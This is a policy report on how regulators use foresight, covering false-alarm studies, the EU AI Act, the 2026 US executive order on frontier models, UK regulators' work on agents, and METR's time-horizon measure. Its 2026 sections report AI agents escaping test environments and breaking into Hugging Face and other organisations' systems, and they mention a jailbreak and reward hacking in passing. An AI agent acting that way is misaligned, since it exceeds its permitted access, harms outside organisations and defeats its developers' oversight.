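Asbestos and CFCs are famous because the warnings about them were right. Someone who studies only such cases will conclude that governments should act on warnings sooner, because they won't see the warnings that turned out to be wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume of case studies, acknowledges that in most of the cases in both volumes, governments failed to act on a warning. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that turned out to be unnecessary, but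 received none they considered suitable.

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which updates *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as excessive regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had restricted something or taken similar action, and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

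Only four of the 88 supposed cases of unnecessary regulation were confirmed. About a third involved real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included scares that never led to a rule, activities with some other danger that the critics had ignored, and attempts to reduce one risk that would have increased another.

The four false alarms were quite different from one another:

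- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before. It wasn't.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
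- From the late 1960s American regulators held back approvals for irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat.

The swine flu case is the most useful for a planner. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and some colleagues rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached people before large outbreaks began.

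President Gerald Ford said he "would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". About 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December 1976. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease occurred in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million others. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and later paid $83 million in compensation.

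Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision wasn't obviously wrong, given what scientists knew in 1976. That is fair for making the vaccine, but less so for continuing the campaign. Before it ended, a British study of six volunteers and an American study of monkeys had both suggested that the virus was mild. Deciding in advance what evidence would stop the campaign might have avoided some of the harm.

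The saccharin mistake did much less harm, because a label lets people decide for themselves and is easy to remove. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how the regulator responds. An unnecessary ban on agents making payments could deprive disabled users of a valuable service for years, a much greater harm than the nuisance of an unnecessary duty to report incidents.

### What critics say about the count

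Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count false alarms but says the 2007 study's criteria label many uncertain risks as real. For instance, the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms.

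The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, makes a related complaint in an article on the Cambridge Network website. It says that the definition makes the low count almost inevitable, because a scare that led to no formal rule can't qualify, however much damage it does. Its best example is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led some parents to leave their children unprotected. The group is wrong to say that the Agency's chapter considers the science on MMR unsettled. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link, and exclude the case because no government restricted the vaccine. But the group is right that public alarm can do harm even when regulators don't act.

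The biggest problem is that the 88 cases in the sample are ones critics had already complained about, so they can't show what share of all precautionary rules proved unnecessary. To find that out, someone would need to compile a complete list of such rules and check how each one turned out.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample by starting with warnings. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he re-examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971, using a list that another researcher had compiled in the 1970s. He judged 13 of the 31 warnings, about 42%, to be false, compared with fewer than 5% of the cases in the Agency's count. The two figures measure different things, since a false warning often leads to no rule. Mazur's figure is more relevant to a regulator deciding how seriously to take a new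 warning, although it is based on only 31 old cases.

A regulator can't avoid both kinds of error, but it can decide how much evidence to require before acting. The European Environment Agency describes a range of standards, from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law, and says the choice should depend on the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong either way. Britain had reasonable grounds for suspecting asbestos in 1911. Officials required more proof and so chose, knowingly or not, to make workers bear the risk in the meantime.

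### What evaluations of foresight have found

Individual cases can't show whether foresight usually helps. Evaluations of government programmes might, but there are few of them. Cassingena Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*, a review for the innovation charity Nesta, looked at national programmes that had been evaluated, some formally by an international panel and others only by themselves. She concluded that the evidence for effects on policy was limited.

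Foresight exercises are hard to evaluate, partly because their final effects can take years to appear, by which time many other policies have changed too. Some effects, such as new contacts between researchers and companies, may be visible by the end of an exercise. Organisers also often disagree about what an exercise is for. If one sponsor wants a list of research priorities and another wants people to get to know each other, one can consider the project a success and the other a failure.

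Cassingena Harper found some support for using foresight to set priorities, build a shared vision, make decisions more robust and bring people closer to consensus. These findings come from innovation policy, where governments mostly decide what to fund. They may not carry over to regulation, where some participants in a foresight workshop will have to pay to comply with the resulting rules.

Evaluators have hardly ever checked whether foresight exercises were accurate. The main exception is Japan's national surveys of experts, which ran for almost 40 years. Their forecasts were reasonably accurate, though accuracy varied by sector. But even accurate forecasts are of little use to the public if officials don't act on them.

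The Government Office for Science's *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) examined foresight across whole governments instead of in single projects. The School of International Futures, which advises governments on foresight, used published literature and interviews to prepare case studies of eight countries, including Singapore, Finland, Canada and the United States. It also held a half-day workshop with leading practitioners. The study found no single way to make foresight effective. Its recommendations included a central unit close to the centre of government, skilled staff in each department, visible champions, and policymakers who take part in the work.

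This advice is plausible, but the study can't show that these features cause better decisions. It covered countries that already took foresight seriously, and its evidence came largely from people who do foresight for a living. A stronger design would have compared these countries with similar ones that had no such system, or tracked what happened to particular recommendations. The study is more convincing when it reports a failure. Many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a major issue, yet governments had not sustained their attention to the issue or built its implications into policy.

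The OECD calls this gap between foresight and action an "impact gap" and blames it largely on institutions that have no regular way to use foresight in decisions. Foresight units can also be short-lived. Portugal closed its Department of Planning and Foresight in 2012 and created a centre with a similar role in 2021. The EU has tried to make foresight routine by including it in its official guidance for preparing and evaluating laws. An independent board checks the results, and it judged in its 2022 report that 18 of the impact assessments it examined had dealt with foresight adequately. This is evidence that officials are including foresight in their assessments, but not that it changed the laws they wrote.

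Robinson, Schoen and colleagues, in *Policy lensing of future-oriented strategic intelligence*, point out that handing foresight work to specialists brings quality control but also moves it further from policymakers.

In a May 2026 article, Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni identify four obstacles to using foresight in policymaking, according to a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026). Nobody has agreed on standards for good foresight, scenarios don't translate directly into actions, many officials don't know how to interpret them, and taking part can require days or even years. De Vito and Taffoni recommend methods that outsiders can inspect and challenge, exercises designed for a particular decision, and a wider mix of participants. They see foresight as an addition to other evidence, not a source of recommendations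 by itself.

Two examples of past foresight are a set of UK scenarios for reaching net zero emissions and a horizon-scanning programme run by EU institutions. In *The Future Isn’t Evidence. Until You Act On It*, Morrison notes that the UK report explicitly avoided making prescriptions, and that in both cases the public became involved late and its influence is hard to trace. Morrison promotes his own planning method as the solution, so he has some stake in his account of why foresight fails. Still, the UK's scenarios for AI have the same limitation, because they leave each department to work out its own response.

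### Experiments on scenarios and decisions

A controlled experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers would give some officials a scenario exercise and others an ordinary briefing, then compare the rules they proposed. No such experiment with regulators seems to have been published, but a few researchers have run similar ones with students and business planners.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that management students who used scenario planning were less swayed by how a problem was worded and made better decisions in a business case. In a 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, using several scenarios made experienced transport planners more likely to prefer investments they could adapt later, but didn't consistently raise or lower their confidence in their judgements.

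The second result is encouraging for anyone who wants regulators to write adaptable rules, and it is more relevant than the first because the participants were professionals judging decisions in their own field. But both experiments measured opinions soon after an exercise. A regulator's preference for flexibility might not last through two years of consultation, lobbying and staff changes, the stages at which pandemic planning failed.

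### Where foresight did lead to action

Five cases can suggest what makes foresight work but are too few to prove it, and the evaluations rely heavily on practitioners' opinions. Some conditions for success appear in both the cases and the evaluations, however, which makes them more credible.

Where foresight led to timely rules, the most consistent factor was that policymakers were waiting for the results. Ministers had asked Warnock for advice on a question they knew they would have to settle. The computer trading report arrived while the EU was still negotiating. Cassingena Harper likewise found that foresight is most useful when its organisers have strong links to senior policymakers and deliver in time for a decision. This timing has to be planned, so a regulator that expects to review its consumer guidance in 2028 should probably start its scenario work in 2027.

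Successful advice was also specific enough to put into law. A drafter can write down a fourteen-day limit or a pause in trading after a sharp fall, and an inspector can check that it is followed. Scenarios rarely contain anything this specific, so someone has to turn them into proposals before the participants move on to other jobs.

In several cases, a partial measure came first. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans, the voluntary licensing of embryo research and the draft pandemic bill all took much less time than a complete set of rules, and they covered part of the problem while the argument about the rest continued. The 1931 asbestos rules show the danger of this approach. They made the problem seem settled, and the government left them largely unchanged for 38 years. A partial measure therefore needs a review date or a trigger that obliges someone to go further.

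It also helped when the people a rule would affect could accept it. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and embryo researchers preferred licences to the ban that Parliament had nearly passed. Companies that sell agents might more readily accept limits on what the agents can spend if the alternative were unlimited liability for mistaken purchases.

Finally, foresight seldom produced a rule without some dramatic event. Governments acted only after the ozone hole, the flash crash and a television documentary about a dying woman, and even Warnock's committee followed a birth that made front pages around the world. Regulators can't choose when such events happen, but they can decide what to prepare beforehand. After the first widely reported disaster involving AI agents, ministers will probably want a rule within weeks, and they are likely to use whatever draft already exists.

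## How plans for regulating AI have fared since 2021

During 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing got into other organisations' computers without permission. By then, the European Union had a law that it had proposed five years earlier. US officials had only begun to carry out a new presidential order when they faced their first emergency. The UK had two foresight papers on agents and a list of guidance it had yet to write.

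### The EU planned for uses, then added models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems for listed "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit, would need risk management, records and human oversight. Chatbot providers would have to inform people that they were talking to a machine, and most other AI would face no new duties.

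The Commission expected its list of high-risk uses to become outdated, so it gave itself the power to add more without a new law, as long as they fell within eight broad areas such as employment and policing. This was a sensible precaution, but it only allowed for more uses and did not address systems that may have no particular intended use. A large language model can rank job applicants, write poems or plan a holiday, and its developer may not have had any of these specifically in mind.

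National governments noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed that general-purpose AI shouldn't fall under the Act merely because someone had put it on the market. France, which chaired next, proposed in May 2022 that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems themselves. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, the governments adopted a version of the French proposal but left the details to a later measure.

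ChatGPT's popularity made it urgent to decide whether the EU's AI Act should regulate the underlying models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on their developers. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead, but negotiators settled on binding rules in December. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, and developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, also have to assess and reduce the dangers.

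EU officials saw early that the draft AI Act lacked rules for general-purpose models, but they agreed on those rules only after ChatGPT's release. They could add them fairly easily because they were still negotiating the law, just as they were still negotiating trading rules when the UK's report on computer trading came out. Even so, the duties on models didn't apply until August 2025, two years and eight months after the release, and the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year.

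### How the Act applies to agents

The final text doesn't define AI agents or treat them as a separate category. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the general definitions are broad enough to cover them. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, and its interface usually makes it an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply. For an agent that books holidays, this means roughly the following:

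- The agent must not manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- Since August 2026, its provider has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.
- If the underlying model has systemic risk, the model's developer has to consider what it could do autonomously and with tools. The Commission can also take autonomy and tool use into account when it decides which models have systemic risk.
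- The high-risk requirements probably don't apply, because booking holidays isn't on the list.

Because of how the 2021 proposal was designed, whether an agent's provider must build in records and human oversight depends mainly on what the provider sells the agent for, even if the agent can spend a customer's money. If a small business asks its general-purpose agent to shortlist job applicants, the agent is doing something on the high-risk list. The Act makes a company responsible if it changes a system's purpose in this way, but that rule is hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps.

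The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". An early version of them raised questions about whether agents always count as AI systems (MLex, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, was still assessing the new risks. It has also invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security.

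Agent providers must also follow other EU laws. Besides the AI Act and sector-specific rules, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists seven, including laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. Where the AI Act has a gap, a provider may therefore still have duties under another law.

### A delay, and a trigger that lawmakers rejected

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's main requirements through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by a Spanish law firm, sets out the new dates:

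| Requirement | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| A supervised testing scheme in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 | 12 months |

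The high-risk rules for listed uses will now take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money to meet that deadline, while others had correctly bet on a delay.

The Commission originally suggested something close to a trigger, with the high-risk rules starting six or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. National governments and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, the latest that the Commission's version would have allowed. Companies got certainty, but the EU gave up the chance to start earlier if the standards were ready.

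The rejected trigger depended only on whether companies had the means to comply. It would not have brought the rules forward if agents had spread quickly or begun to harm people. A regulator designing a trigger may need conditions for both companies' ability to comply and the spread or harms of agents, since a rule won't protect many people if nobody knows how to follow it.

The amendments also partly settled who supervises agents. The AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the agent and its model. Exceptions include systems that financial institutions use under their own sector's rules. National authorities generally supervise an agent that a start-up builds on someone else's model. Two shopping agents that look identical to a customer could therefore have different supervisors.

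### The AI Office's first test

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

That summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations. On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

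It isn't clear whether the Act gives the AI Office power over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is essentially product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

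The Commission's reading makes more practical sense, because a duty to assess a model's dangers is most useful before anyone can buy the model. But Gori's point still matters for enforcement, because a recall does little about a model that its developer never released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

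The rules on reporting incidents have had problems too. Developers of models with systemic risk must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay" (Euronews, September 2026). The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty already applied in May, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it until August.

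The EU had foreseen that developers might lose control of an advanced model and had made them responsible for assessing that risk, but it had thought less about accidents before release. The AI Office took about ten weeks from its first day of enforcement to reach a reported investigation, which is quick compared with the five years it took to obtain its powers. However, Soares quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, as warning that information requests alone don't amount to enforcement.

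### The United States acted before it had a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. The White House then worked on an executive order about such models, an early version of which proposed 90 days of government review before release. On 21 May the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version allowed for only 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

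President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, including a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order explicitly ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

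This plan had several parts of a trigger: an indicator, a future threshold, and a named decision-maker (the director of the National Security Agency). But it didn't oblige developers to do anything when a model crossed the threshold. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a compulsory system that the government chose not to build.

The emergency came before officials had finished even the voluntary version:

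| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order, with a 60-day deadline |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shuts both down for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows listed partners to use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
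| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Anthropic says it will begin restoring access the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the voluntary framework but don't publish it |

The 12 June letter required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including its own foreign employees. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains, Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the dispute began when an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed it on to officials.

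The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could turn the model into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

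### Did any threshold govern the decision?

No threshold set in advance appears to have governed the licence requirement. Officials had until 1 August to produce the order's threshold, but they acted on 12 June. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce imposed the requirement on the two models by name. A threshold would normally apply to any model with the same ability, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable hacking skills. Rozenshtein calls the result a "standardless export letter". Officials never published their reasoning, so they may have had a private standard, but Anthropic says they didn't give the company one.

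Even a finished benchmark might not have settled the dispute, because it would have measured how well a model can hack, and the dispute was mostly about how easily a user could get past the safeguards. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before launch testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside firms. The government therefore had a good chance to examine Fable 5 before its release, but nobody had agreed what result would stop the launch or what a company should do if someone found a flaw afterwards.

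Officials could act so quickly because a 2018 law already let Commerce impose an export licence requirement on a company at once by sending it a letter, without the usual public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted it too.

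The government's quick action forced Anthropic, by the company's account, to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Officials reversed the decision in less than three weeks. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether the controls were a response to a false alarm, as Anthropic's account implies, or, as Sacks's account suggests, may have prevented serious attacks. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacked both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for them. One such remedy would have been a deadline for fixing the flaw, with hacking-related requests blocked in the meantime.

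Afterwards, a voluntary system began to look compulsory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which he called "bad news". Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies will now treat such requests as orders because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center often criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports this part of the argument.

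By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare article, it remained unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There is a case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. If the procedure is secret, developers can't plan around a threshold because they don't know what follows from crossing it, and nobody outside government can count the false alarms.

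The United States moved very fast by the standards of earlier technologies, finishing a framework about four months after Anthropic's announcement. It had foreseen that hacking ability would be the first serious problem. But its most forceful action relied on an older law and a single report, and the plan followed seven weeks later.

### What followed the UK's foresight papers

The UK has had no comparable emergency, so its plans have had an easier test. The ICO published its report on agents in January 2026 and the DRCF followed in March. Neither paper created any new duties, and the DRCF told readers not to take its paper as a sign of current or future policy. Whether these papers led to anything therefore depends on the work of the individual regulators:

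| Step | What the regulator planned | Finished by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| DRCF paper on agents | Publication in 2026 | Yes, in March |
| CMA guidance on agents and consumer law | Advice on complying with existing law | Yes, in March |
| ICO guidance on automated decisions | Public consultations from 2026, then an update | No final version confirmed |
| ICO statutory code on AI and automated decisions | A code with more legal weight than guidance | No, still in preparation |
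| FCA's Mills Review | A report to the FCA's board in summer 2026 | No resulting rules confirmed |

In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, including what happens when agents act for consumers. The Mills Review resembles a foresight exercise, but the people who could act on its advice had asked for it, as with the Warnock committee. A recommendation to the FCA's board would still have to go through several steps before it became a rule.

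The foresight papers probably prompted little of the other work. The ICO was updating its guidance on automated decisions because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had changed the law. It had promised both the update and the code in June 2025, seven months before its report on agents. The CMA published its guidance earlier in March than the DRCF published its paper, so the paper can't have prompted it, although the CMA's specialists may have learned something from the joint workshop. The ICO could still use the foresight work to improve its guidance, for instance by covering agents that make many small decisions on the way to a large one.

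The regulators foresaw many of the problems that agents could cause for consumers, and their papers covered these in more detail than the EU's Act or the American order. They paid less attention to the kind of incident that happened in 2026. The DRCF kept to risks that its members have the powers to address, which mostly arise when firms deploy agents. In its high-capability scenarios, the ICO assumed that developers would have become better at controlling their agents. If an agent escaped a laboratory and copied customer records, the data breach would still fall within the ICO's remit.

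Eleven months after the ICO's report, the UK had new guidance on agents but no new binding rule written for them. Existing law already covers a good deal, so that isn't necessarily slow. But the ICO named only the year its consultations would start and gave no date for finishing the guidance, so no one can say whether the work is late.

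## Measuring what agents can do

An adaptive plan only works if somebody notices in time that agents have become more capable. But a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, can measure the wrong thing, as the planned American hacking tests might have done in the dispute over Fable 5. A regulator therefore has to decide which harm it is worried about before choosing a measurement.

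### What a regulator needs from a capability indicator

A good indicator of capability would have all of the following:

- Relevance to the harm. If the worry is mistaken purchases, the test should involve buying things. A high score in competition mathematics is a poor guide to whether an agent will order two sofas instead of one.
- Repeatability. Two teams testing the same agent should get roughly the same result.
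- Room at the top. Once the best agents solve nearly every task, their scores stop rising even if the agents keep improving. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.
- Independence from developers. The company that sells an agent shouldn't also choose the tasks, run the test and decide what to publish.
- Speed. A result that arrives six months after an agent's release may describe a version that customers no longer use.

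Getting all five at once is hard. Realistic tasks often need people to judge the results, which is slow and makes scores less repeatable. Keeping tasks secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks are any good. Developers can test a model before anyone else, though they have the most to gain from a flattering result. A regulator will probably need two or three indicators with different weaknesses.

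### How the time horizon works

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, the non-profit testing organisation whose figures the Government Office for Science used. METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

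1. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person.
2. An agent attempts the same tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools, six times each.
3. Software marks the attempts. People then check suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a pass mark without doing the task properly.
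4. METR plots success against the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling in length covers the same distance on the chart, and fits an S-shaped curve.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

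OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. A curve through those two points has a k of about 0.815, and gives these predictions:

| Time a skilled person takes | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
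| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, and few people would let an agent spend their money if it failed one time in five. The 99% row would matter much more to a consumer regulator, but it is only an extrapolation of the curve into a range that METR hasn't measured well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

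The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer could do in two hours on the first day. An experienced employee might need much less time.

Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but at very different levels. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can do 12 hours of an insurance broker's work.

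### From four minutes to the end of the scale

The best models of March 2024 had a horizon of about four minutes. The first five rows below come from METR's estimates of January 2026, and the last from Cotra:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
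| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the earlier example because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, expanding it from 170 to 228 and correcting or removing some of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model hadn't changed, while that of the GPT-4 version in the table fell by 57%. A regulator that tracks the horizon over time has to compare figures from the same set of tasks, or it may mistake the effect of a revised test for a change in what agents can do.

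The estimated speed of progress also depends on when the measurement starts. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over an 18-month lead time, the horizon would grow about sevenfold at the slowest of these rates and more than seventyfold at the fastest.

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The expanded set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the limit of its ability, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide.

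On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The measure had reached its limit only a month after Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability. A regulator relying on the time horizon would have known that agents were improving, but not by how much.

On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one such task, the models designed new tests of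 AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models are improving even on these tasks. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a trend is harder to establish when people have to judge every answer.

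Consumer agents will probably face some tasks with results that are easy to check and others with results that are not. Anyone can check whether an agent found the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon. It is harder to tell whether it chose the right life insurance, because that is partly a matter of judgement and the customer's family may not find out for 30 years. A regulator shouldn't assume that an agent is ready for the second kind of task because it does well at the first.

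METR may eventually have a different problem, because the idea of a long task becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that one person usually has to fix a bug alone, but several people can divide up a month-long project. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them up. This matters less for shopping agents, because household errands are usually short.

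### How far to trust the number

METR's horizon depends on its timings of people, which it treats as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without that assumption. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could really be about 5 hours or about 28 hours.

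The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, so errors in the human times are less of a concern for the rate of growth than for any single horizon. The choice of tasks and starting date still makes a large difference to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect it.

A more basic criticism is that equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures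 they used.

They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

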